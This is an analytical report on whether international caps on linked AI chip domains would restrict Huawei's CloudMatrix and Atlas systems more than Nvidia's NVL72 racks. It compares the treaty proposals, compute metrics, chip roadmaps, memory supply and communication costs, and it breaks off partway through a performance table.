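# Whether caps on linked AI chips would bind China harder than the United States

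## Scale-up domains and the proposals to cap them

Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and they use very fast links to join some of those chips into groups called scale-up domains. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sells the GB200 NVL72, a domain of 72 chips that fills a rack. Its Chinese competitor, Huawei, sells the CloudMatrix384, which uses 384 chips to make up for the weakness of each one, the Ascend 910C. Several researchers have proposed international AI agreements that would limit how many chips a domain may hold, or how fast data may travel into and out of it.

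If an agreement set the limit at 72 chips, the Nvidia rack would comply as it stands. Huawei would have to split its system, for example into six groups of 64, and its largest permitted group would be about four fifths smaller than the one it sells today.

Of the Huawei and Nvidia systems, a 72-chip limit would restrict only Huawei's. Huawei would keep all 384 chips and could still connect the smaller groups through a slower network, so its loss would depend on what the chips are doing. The limit would also restrict Google. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the networks inside these systems, reports that Google's Ironwood design scales to 9,216 chips. The limit would shrink that group by more than 99%.

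### Two networks

Large AI clusters usually have two networks. The scale-up network joins the chips inside a domain, and the scale-out network joins domains to one another, across many racks or a whole building. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of scientific computing on Huawei's chips, describes servers of four Ascend 910Cs that use Huawei's own HCCS links for scale-up traffic and a separate network for scale-out traffic. The scale-out network uses remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read another's memory without involving its processor. "Chip" here means the package. Each 910C package holds two dies, or pieces of silicon, so a CloudMatrix384 would count as 768 under a treaty that counted dies instead.

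The two networks differ in speed. A current high-end adapter for scale-out traffic carries 800 gigabits per second, or 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and several chips may share it. The data then typically crosses several layers of switches and competes with other traffic. Xu and colleagues estimate that demanding workloads inside a domain need roughly 100 to 500 GB/s for every chip, and that each joint operation has to finish within a few to a few tens of microseconds.

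Xu and colleagues define a scale-up domain by its performance, without fixing a number of chips. A network qualifies if it connects enough chips for the workload, with enough bandwidth and a short enough delay. This definition is sensible for engineers but awkward for a treaty, because a cap on chip count needs a boundary that inspectors can find, and the same cables could form a domain for one model but not for another.

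### How a model is spread over chips

The fast links matter because some of the ways engineers divide a model's work among chips need far more communication than others.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. The groups then combine their gradients, the corrections that training applies to the model's parameters. This exchange is large but normally happens only once per training step. During inference, when a finished model answers users, the copies don't need to communicate. Several of the proposals below rely on this difference between training and inference.

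Pipeline parallelism assigns each group of chips consecutive model layers. Each group computes its layers and passes the intermediate results, or activations, to the next group, so only adjacent groups exchange data.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. The chips compute parts of the same matrix multiplication and must combine their partial results before the model can continue, which happens repeatedly in every layer. Xu and colleagues calculate what this requires for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B split over eight chips. When the model processes an input batch of 8,192 tokens (word fragments), each chip sends about 470 megabytes per exchange, and finishing that in two milliseconds takes 235 GB/s. When the model generates text, each exchange carries very little data, and delay becomes the problem. The model has 126 layers, with an assumed two exchanges in each. To produce a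 token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and spend at most a tenth of that time on communication, it must finish each exchange in 4 to 10 microseconds.

Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, routes each token to 8 of 256 experts. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, so each token's data travels to its experts and back, in bursts that are hard to predict.

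Engineers try to keep tensor and expert traffic inside the domain and let the rest cross the scale-out network, but they do not always succeed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the experts spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so expert traffic also crossed the scale-out network. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 16,000 Nvidia H100s while splitting each layer over only eight. A cap on domain size therefore does not limit the size of a training run. Stopping large training runs would also require restricting the links between domains.

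### Counting compute instead of chips

Chips differ so much that the number of chips in a domain is a poor measure of what it can do. US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length puts different precisions on one scale, since a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision gets the same score. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard of comparison, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

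A chip's rating in H100-equivalents is its peak performance divided by that of one H100. Xu and colleagues give a peak of about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the Ascend 910C. Its TPP is 780 × 16, or 12,480, and dividing by the H100's 15,824 gives 0.79 H100-equivalents. The 384 chips of a CloudMatrix384 total about 303. Nvidia's B200, from the same generation as the chips in the 72-chip rack, peaks at 2,250 trillion, or 2.28 H100-equivalents, so 72 of them total about 164.

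The Huawei system has 5.3 times as many chips as the Nvidia rack but only 1.8 times as much peak computing performance. Much of the dispute over fairness is about whether a treaty should measure systems by chip count or by peak performance.

### What the proposals would limit, and why

The idea of capping a group of chips appeared in work on export controls. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a report on technical features that could exempt chips from US export restrictions. One of these features was the "fixed set". Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, credit the report with the idea and describe a fixed set as a small set of tightly linked chips that is hard to network with further chips.

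*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the cap. The fixed pod comes preassembled, and its chips may exchange data at high speed only with each other. They check for altered firmware or added chips and stop working if they find either. Under the adjustable cap, each chip carries a cryptographic identity and a limit on either the number of chips that may connect or the total bandwidth between them. A regulator can raise or lower the limit depending on what the owner is permitted to do.

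Both versions let an auditor know which chips took part in a training run and so check the developer's account of it. Where the danger is great enough, they also let a government keep an unauthorised owner from assembling a supercomputer. O'Gara and colleagues leave open the size of the pod and the speed of its outside links. They also warn that the owner of several pods might tamper with only a few chips and use them as a bridge to carry averaged gradients between pods. The adjustable version is harder to use between rival states because it requires an authority that both trust to hold the key.

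In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement. One of their answers is a data centre that cannot take part in a large training run, such as a pod of 128 chips with fast links inside and very slow links to the outside. A language model in the pod can still serve users, because text takes up little bandwidth. But the outside links would be too slow for a training run across many pods, which would have to exchange gradients. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not need to see the owner's code.

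That design relies mainly on limiting the bandwidth of the pod's outside link. Pod size also matters because the limit does not restrict training inside the pod, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin list among the method's weaknesses. The bigger the pod, the bigger the model its owner could train there.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on catastrophic risk from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. To make these limits enforceable, it would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Owners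 who accept monitoring may build clusters far above that threshold. The draft names both the GB200 NVL72 and the CloudMatrix384 as systems it would cover.

The notes to the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give three reasons for setting the limit on unmonitored chips at 16 H100s. At a realistic but optimistic rate, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so they would be poorly suited to a banned run. They also cost around $500,000 in 2025, which few hobbyists spend. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, since small clusters are hard to find.

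The definition also has a memory test, which affects the two countries' chips differently. A cluster is subject to monitoring if it exceeds either the computing power of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. It takes 21 Ascend 910Cs to exceed the computing limit but only 11, at 128 gigabytes each, to exceed the memory limit. Eight B200s are enough to exceed either. The memory test therefore halves the number of 910Cs that can be linked without monitoring, though this makes no practical difference for systems of 72 or 384 chips, which are far over both limits.

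A separate article would let the treaty's technical body restrict bandwidth and delay between chips, or between chips and the data centre's network, so that inspectors could tell permitted inference from prohibited training. Scher and colleagues give no figures for these restrictions.

Their ban on large runs is a reason to care about the size of an isolated domain. If chips sustain 40% of their 16-bit peak, the rate that Xu and colleagues use for training, an isolated CloudMatrix384 would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a little over three months. An isolated group of 72 B200s would take about six months, and 72 of the Huawei chips would take some 17. If a cap is meant to keep an isolated group from completing a forbidden run, a limit of 72 chips leaves a margin of safety almost three times as wide for China as for the United States, so a drafter with that aim would have little reason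 to base the limit on the number of chips.

Other proposals tend to favour compute as the measure for a similar reason. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include fixed sets among the hardware controls for a Compute Pause Button, which would make training above a given threshold practically impossible. But they reject interconnect bandwidth as the trigger for a pause because they consider it too complex and variable, and prefer to count operations.

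Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that five restrict bandwidth or delay. Two of the eight set thresholds in operations per second. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10<sup>17</sup> and prohibit anything above 10<sup>19</sup>. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets the same two thresholds at 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup>. The table below compares the two systems with the proposed levels, assuming that *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* refer to 16-bit operations.

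| Proposal | Quantity limited | Level named | Nvidia, 72 chips | Huawei, 384 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pod (O'Gara and colleagues) | Chips per pod and outside bandwidth | Left open | Depends on level | Depends on level |
| Adjustable cap (O'Gara and colleagues) | Chips, or total bandwidth between them | Left open | Depends on level | Depends on level |
| Restricted pod (Scher and Thiergart) | Outside bandwidth, for a pod of given size | 128 chips, as an example | Fits in one pod | Needs three pods |
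| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Compute or memory | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | Monitored | Monitored |
| *A Narrow Path* | Compute | 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second for a licence | Above | Above |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Compute | 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a licence | Below | Below |

Every proposed threshold stated in units of compute is either above both systems or below both. The one figure stated in chips falls between them, and Scher and Thiergart offer it only as an illustration. None of the proposals sets a limit of 72 chips, the number in the Nvidia rack. The charge that a cap would discriminate against China therefore applies to a possible rule, which drafters could still avoid.

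These are all proposals. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and Koopmanschap and Barten in July 2026 assessed the measures as plans that states might adopt. The technology is also at an early stage. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a bandwidth limit that same month on four chips in two servers, and they concede that the owner of the machines could trivially falsify the readings.

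### Three meanings of "binds harder"

People who say a cap would bind China harder may be talking about today's hardware. A cap binds a state that would otherwise build beyond it, and the quickest test is to compare the limit with the systems already on sale. If the cap were 72 chips, Huawei's system would exceed it, Nvidia's rack would be exactly at it, and Google's system would be 128 times the limit. The result can change with the next product. Nvidia has announced a larger system, the Vera Rubin Ultra NVL576, and UALink, an industry standard for scale-up networks, allows domains of up to 1,024 chips.

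The claim may also concern useful performance, which the number of chips lost from a domain measures poorly. Splitting a CloudMatrix384 into six groups does not reduce its peak computing performance. The split hurts work that ran better across more chips than one group now holds, and the amount of such work depends on the model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If 80% of each chip's memory is usable, as Xu and colleagues assume, the model fills 55 Ascend 910Cs or 39 B200s. Either country could run it inside a 72-chip domain. The Ascend group would have 17 chips' worth of memory left for users' conversations, while the B200 group would have 33 chips' worth, with more memory per chip. Huawei's customers would lose some useful performance under the cap, but far less than four fifths of it.

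The claim that caps would bind China harder may instead be about growth. A cap of 400 chips per domain would require no immediate change to either the Nvidia rack or the CloudMatrix384. But Huawei competes by adding chips to the domain, and it could add only 16 more, while Nvidia could add 328 and keep putting faster chips into its existing 72 places. Such a cap would be a capability freeze, because it would hold one state near its present level and leave its rival's main route to growth open. A cap of 400 H100-equivalents would limit chip speed as well as number. Huawei could add about 120 more Ascend 910Cs before reaching it, and Nvidia would reach it with 72 chips once they were about two and a half times as fast as the B200.

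## How Huawei trades chip count for chip quality

Huawei builds large domains because it cannot obtain the best chips. Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, explained this in a speech at a company conference in September 2025, published as *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). He said that mainland China will lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time" and that Huawei has to get its computing power from the manufacturing processes available to it. Huawei therefore connects more chips in a SuperPoD, its name for a scale-up domain. Xu said the company began work in 2019 on UnifiedBus, the protocol that joins these chips, for the same reason.

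### Why each chip is weaker

A chip's performance depends partly on how many transistors fit on it. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that Huawei increasingly relies on, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre on its best mass-production process. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million on the process for Nvidia's new Rubin generation. These figures come from *Huawei's Roadmap to 2031* by the research organisation Epoch AI. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's roughly twofold lead to last through 2030.

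A designer can make up for fewer transistors per square millimetre by using a larger die, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random with density D, a die of area A has none with probability e<sup>−DA</sup>, so the share of working dies falls exponentially as die area grows. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would.

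This probably explains why Huawei made its newest dies smaller. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that TSMC made most of them and that Huawei evaded sanctions by buying through another company, Sophgo. The next chip, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%.

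Memory is another weakness. AI chips hold a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the processor. Chinese manufacturers have only begun to produce it in quantity, so Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions. The 950PR, for the compute-heavy work of reading a user's input, has cheaper memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s). The 950DT, for training models and generating text, has 4 TB/s. Nvidia's B300 has 8 TB/s and Rubin has 22 TB/s. Xu announced the 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory, but the cabinets on Huawei's product page have 96 gigabytes per chip. Epoch AI thinks the smaller version has shorter stacks, which are easier for CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce.

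Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, is slower at 16-bit arithmetic than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei's product page lists 31.1 PFLOPS at 16 bits for a cabinet of 64 950DTs (one PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is 486 trillion operations per second for each chip, compared with 780 trillion for the 910C. The 950DT can also run nearly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers and nearly four times as fast with 4-bit numbers, so it suits models that tolerate low precision. But it rates just under 0.5 H100-equivalents, compared with 0.79 for the 910C, so Huawei needs more chips per unit of compute than it did in 2025.

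Under Xu's roadmap, performance doubles in each of the next two generations, the Ascend 960 and 970. SMIC's next process should add only about 20% to transistor density, so Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which are harder to make without faults. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, but this will not reach the Ascend line until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked logic in 2028, and Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. A treaty signed this decade would therefore apply while Huawei still depends on large domains.

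### How many Ascends equal an Nvidia rack

If q is the peak performance of one chip and n the number of chips in a domain, the domain's peak performance is n × q. To match an Nvidia domain, Huawei needs

n<sub>Huawei</sub> = n<sub>Nvidia</sub> × (q<sub>Nvidia</sub> ÷ q<sub>Huawei</sub>).

Nvidia's B300 peaks at 13.5 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, 6.75 times the 2 PFLOPS of Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei therefore needs 486 chips (72 × 6.75) to match a rack of 72 B300s.

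That calculation uses the performance Xu announced. The chips in Huawei's cabinets reach only 1.78 PFLOPS each, which raises the number to 546. *Ascend 910*, Lockwood's reference page on the chip family, lists versions of the 950 with 36, 32 and 28 cores, and the cabinet's figures match a 32-core chip. Chipmakers commonly sell partly defective dies with some cores switched off, so low yields can also reduce q.

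Epoch AI projects that the gap per chip will reach about 17.5 in 2027, the ratio of Rubin's 35 PFLOPS to the Ascend 950's 2. Huawei would then need 1,260 chips to match 72 Rubins. But in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the first version of the Ascend 960, which should reach 4 PFLOPS, to the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's next step, Rubin Ultra, has reportedly slipped to 2028. If both dates hold, the newest chips on sale for most of 2027 will be Rubin and the Ascend 960. The gap between them would be 8.75, which is wider than today's but half of Epoch AI's projection.

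| Nvidia domain | Huawei chip | Performance ratio per chip | Huawei chips needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 B300s | Ascend 950 | 6.75 | 486 |
| 72 Rubins | Ascend 950 | 17.5 | 1,260 |
| 72 Rubins | Ascend 960 | 8.75 | 630 |
| 576 Rubin Ultras | Ascend 960 | 9.5 | 5,472 |

The last row assumes 38 PFLOPS for Rubin Ultra, Epoch AI's median estimate. The number of Ascends Huawei needs jumps because Nvidia would be adding chips to the domain as well as improving them. That number depends as much on how many chips Nvidia links (n) as on the quality of each chip (q).

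The number of chips Huawei needs also depends on which measure of performance it is trying to match. In 16-bit compute, 334 of the chips in its present cabinets would equal 72 B200s. In memory bandwidth, 144 Ascend 950DTs equal 72 B300s. A domain of 486 Ascend 950DTs, which equals the 72 B300s in 4-bit compute, therefore has 3.4 times their memory bandwidth, which is valuable for generating text.

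Using more chips to make up for weaker ones is expensive. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, 486 Ascends cost $9.7 million and 72 B300s cost $2.9 million, excluding networking.

### Announced, shown and deployed

Huawei's announced systems are much larger than those it has shown or sold, and the table lists them separately. Peak performance is given at 4-bit precision unless marked otherwise, and link speed is the rate at which one chip can send data into the network.

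| System | Chips | Peak performance (PFLOPS) | Link per chip (TB/s) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 300 (16-bit) | 0.4 | Deployed, over 1,000 systems |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as sold | 1,024 | 1,826 | 0.84 | Shown in mid-2026; Atlas 950s in commercial use, number and sizes not given |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as announced | 8,192 | 16,000 | 1.0 | Announced in 2025 for late 2026 |
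| Huawei Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 16,000 | Not given | Presented in September 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960, as announced | 15,488 | 60,000 | 1.1 | Announced in 2025 for late 2027 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 (16-bit) | 0.9 | Shipping |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 972 | 0.9 | Shipping |
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 2,520 | 1.8 | Due in the second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | About 21,900 | 1.8 | Planned for 2028 |

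The CloudMatrix384 is the system with a track record. The name strictly refers to a cloud service, which runs on hardware called the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. Xu said more than 300 of these SuperPoDs had been deployed by September 2025. A year later Huawei said the number had passed 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has its full 384 chips, they hold at least 384,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

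Xu announced the Atlas 950 as a system of 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, covering 1,000 square metres. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) reports that the machine Huawei brought to the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference had 1,024 chips, though it still gives 8,192 as the design's maximum. But Huawei's product page offers at most 1,024, and *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, also gives 1,024 as the maximum for that generation.

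In 2025, Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming Rubin rack. The smaller version on sale has an eighth of the announced chips and about 0.84 times the Rubin rack's computing power. Xu also said the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors, but that ratio used the 144 dies that Nvidia was then counting when it called its rack the NVL144. The rack holds 72 packages, so the announced Atlas 950 would have had 114 times as many chips, and the version on sale has 14 times as many.

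Similarly, Xu announced an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips, and a year later Huawei (2026) launched the Atlas 960E with up to 4,096. Huawei has not launched the 15,488-chip version. Because each Ascend 960 is twice as fast as a 950, a full 960E would match the peak performance of the 8,192-chip Atlas 950.

Nvidia has kept its domains at 72 chips while improving the chips, but Rubin Ultra will come in domains of 144 and 576 chips. Epoch AI thinks the next generation, Feynman, could reach 1,152 chips in eight racks.

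Sources also give different figures for the CloudMatrix384's performance. Xu's figure of up to 300 PFLOPS is 384 chips multiplied by their 16-bit peak of 780 trillion operations per second. Some comparisons use about 230 PFLOPS, or 600 trillion per chip. The lower figure may come from a reported finding, which Lockwood cites, that the 910C delivers 60% of an H100's inference performance, since 60% of the H100's 989 trillion, multiplied by 384, is 228 PFLOPS. If this guess is right, the 230 figure is an estimate of performance in use, and comparing it with the theoretical peak of an Nvidia rack would understate the relative performance of Huawei's system.

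The CloudMatrix384's peak performance is 1.7 times that of the GB200 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. This is slightly below the ratio of 1.8 given earlier because Tom's Hardware assumes that each Nvidia chip can perform 2,500 trillion operations per second.

### Power, optical parts and failures

According to Tom's Hardware, a CloudMatrix384 draws about 559 kilowatts and a GB200 rack about 145. Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much power per unit of 16-bit compute. Patel and colleagues, who published the original analysis, put the ratio at 2.5.

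The extra power use matters less in China than it would elsewhere. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of advanced silicon but not of power, because it has added an entire US grid's worth of generating capacity since 2011. Electricity is also cheap compared with the hardware. Lockwood puts the system's price at $8.2 million. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the rate Tom's Hardware reports for some Chinese regions in 2025, running it at full power for a year costs about $275,000, or 3% of that price.

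The newer Atlas 950 does not appear to be more efficient than the CloudMatrix384 at 16-bit work. Huawei rates a 64-chip Atlas 950 cabinet at about 100 kilowatts. If the cabinet draws that much, it uses 3.2 watts per trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 1.9 for the CloudMatrix384. It is more efficient at lower precision, using 1.7 watts per trillion 8-bit operations per second. Sixteen cabinets, enough for 1,024 chips, would draw about 1.6 megawatts.

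Large domains also need optical links. Xu says copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, and the CloudMatrix384 occupies 16 racks. To convert electrical signals to light and back, it uses 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per AI chip. Nvidia's 72 chips share one rack and communicate over copper. In 2022, Nvidia announced a 256-chip domain with optical links, but Patel and colleagues say it dropped the design because the transceivers and the second tier of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

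Huawei is trying to reduce the power its optical links use. The Atlas 960E puts the optical parts within a few centimetres of the AI chips, an arrangement called near-packaged optics. Huawei says that 5,500 of these optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, about as much power as a CloudMatrix384 uses. TechNode reports 40,000 modules, but Huawei's figure fits the hardware better because 5,500 units at 7.2 terabits per second have the same capacity as 49,500 modules at 800 gigabits per second.

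Every added chip, switch and transceiver can also fail. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives an average of 300 hours between hardware failures for a group of 1,000 Ascend 950s. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a system of 4,096 would have one every 73 hours and a system of 8,192 one every 37 hours. By comparison, Meta's training run for Llama 3.1, on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, stopped 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Per chip, Huawei's figure implies about a sixth as many failures, although Meta counted all unexpected interruptions, not only hardware faults.

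A failure does less damage if the system can work around it quickly. Xu says that UnifiedBus detects a faulty optical path and switches to another within 100 nanoseconds, without disrupting software. Huawei promises 99.8% availability for the Atlas 960E, which would leave about 17 hours of downtime a year. These are the manufacturer's figures, and they have yet to be demonstrated on the 960E in customers' data centres.

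### From a non-blocking network to a layered one

The CloudMatrix384 has a non-blocking fabric, so all its chips can communicate at full rate at the same time. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how Huawei achieved this. The system has 48 servers, each with eight Ascend chips and seven switch chips. A second tier of 112 switch chips, in four separate racks, connects the servers. Each server's links to the second tier have as much total bandwidth as the links inside the server, so traffic does not queue on the way out. Bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within one, and the extra delay is under a microsecond.

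The design uses 448 switch chips to connect 384 AI chips. Each second-tier switch has 48 ports, one for each of the 48 servers, so the design has no room for a 49th. To connect more AI chips at full rate, Huawei would need more optical links and either switches with more ports or a third tier of switches.

To link 8,192 chips, Huawei chose a layered network instead. Each rack connects 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight groups. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but traffic between distant chips passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

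The layers matter because most of the chips that a given chip can exchange data with are outside its own group. In the full system, each chip can exchange data with 8,191 others, of which 63 are in its own rack and 7,168 are in other groups of 1,024. If each chip sent equal amounts of data to all the others, seven eighths of the traffic would cross the top layer. Software can avoid much of this by assigning work that needs heavy communication to nearby chips, though how well that works depends on the model.

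Published bandwidth figures therefore mean different things for Nvidia and Huawei. Each chip in a GB300 rack can send 0.9 TB/s to the others even when all 72 are sending at once. The 1 TB/s that Epoch AI lists for the Atlas 950 is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Comparing the two systems properly requires the Atlas 950's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half. Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish it.

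Nvidia could also build a layered domain of thousands of chips, but it has less reason to, because its chips are strong enough that 72 of them can keep most of the heavy communication inside the rack. Outside the rack, each chip's data rate drops ninefold, to 0.1 TB/s, and Nvidia relies on software to keep demanding traffic off the slower links.

The Atlas 950 on sale has 1,024 chips. It corresponds to one group in the larger design and does not need the top layer. Huawei has not yet shown publicly that the full system performs as a single domain. A cap on chip count would still treat 8,192 chips linked in layers as one domain, even if the most distant chips communicated little faster than they would over a scale-out network.

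### The limit set by total output

Joining chips into larger domains can make them more useful, but it does not increase the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with the combined performance of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, with the performance of 23 million H100s. Nvidia would make 3.9 times as many chips, each with 6.6 times the performance on average, so its total output would be about 26 times Huawei's. At the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, Huawei's output would still be only 6% of Nvidia's. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but Huawei is the largest.

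Only some of Huawei's chips suit its newest domains. Epoch AI's estimate includes 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the older 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT, the chip in the Atlas 950. The 950DTs would fill 312 systems of 1,024 chips, or 39 of 8,192. Xu also announced a cluster of 64 full-size Atlas 950s for the end of 2026. It would need 524,288 chips, more than the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year.

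Memory is the tightest constraint. This year's 910Cs depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Building with many weak chips makes the shortage worse, because each one needs its own memory. A CloudMatrix384 contains 49.2 terabytes of HBM, compared with 13.8 in a GB200 rack. Huawei uses about twice as much HBM as Nvidia for each unit of 16-bit compute.

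虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, reports that Xu conceded that Ascend supply falls far short of domestic demand and urged suppliers to produce more, faster. It also cites a Reuters report that price quotes for the 950DT rose 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because HBM had become more expensive.

The constraint should shift as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would rise from 2.7 times to 9 times, because its chips are improving faster. Together, these ratios imply that Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, and about 100 times as much in 2028. Even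 if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2030 output at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than Nvidia will ship this year.

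## What a larger domain gains in training and inference

A larger domain lets the same chips do more useful work because they exchange data faster. A cap on domain size could take away only that extra work, and how much there is depends on how often the chips have to stop and wait for one another's data.

### Which traffic can wait

When eight chips use tensor parallelism to process 8,192 tokens with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each chip sends about 470 megabytes in each of 252 exchanges, or 118 gigabytes in all. The chips cannot start the next computation until an exchange finishes, so a slow network leaves them idle during each one.

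Pipeline parallelism needs far less bandwidth. When a group of chips finishes its layers, it passes 268 megabytes of activations to the next group once and can start on other tokens while the data travel. Data parallelism moves more data, but only once per training step. If 128 chips hold one copy of the model, each chip sends about 13 gigabytes of gradients per step. That takes about an eighth of a second at 100 GB/s, the speed of a good scale-out link, while a large training step can last many seconds.

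Expert parallelism is closer to tensor parallelism, because the next layer cannot start until the experts' results arrive. Software can hide part of the delay by computing on one half of a batch while the other half moves between chips.

Practical advice follows the same division. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, advises developers to use pipeline parallelism for models that outgrow the fast domain, and to split the model as little as memory allows, because splitting slows training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, written by Huawei engineers, says that an ordinary data-centre network can handle the traffic between domains for most AI workloads.

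Training slows when tensor-parallel traffic has to cross slow links. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) simulated servers of eight H100s training increasingly large models, with tensor parallelism growing in step with the model. As the system grew, run time hardly changed with 3,000 GB/s between servers, but communication time rose rapidly with 80 GB/s. Once there was enough bandwidth, adding more helped less and less.

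### When adding chips stops helping

A simple model shows how communication limits the useful size of a group. The time for one step of work on n chips is roughly

T = C ÷ (n × r) + V ÷ B + w.

The computing time is C ÷ (n × r), where C is the number of operations in the step and r is the rate each chip sustains. The communication time is V ÷ B, where V is the data each chip has to send and B is the speed of its link. The last term, w, covers delays and waiting. Adding chips shortens the computing time, but in tensor parallelism it does not shorten the communication time, because each chip sends about as much data in a large group as in a small one.

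The table applies this model to half a layer of Llama 3.1 405B processing 8,192 tokens, which is the work between two exchanges. It assumes chips sustain 40% of their 16-bit peak, every link runs at full speed and w is zero.

| Chips sharing each layer | Ascend 910C (ms) | Ascend 950DT (ms) | Nvidia B200 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.7 | 17.5 | 4.2 |
| 64 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 384 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

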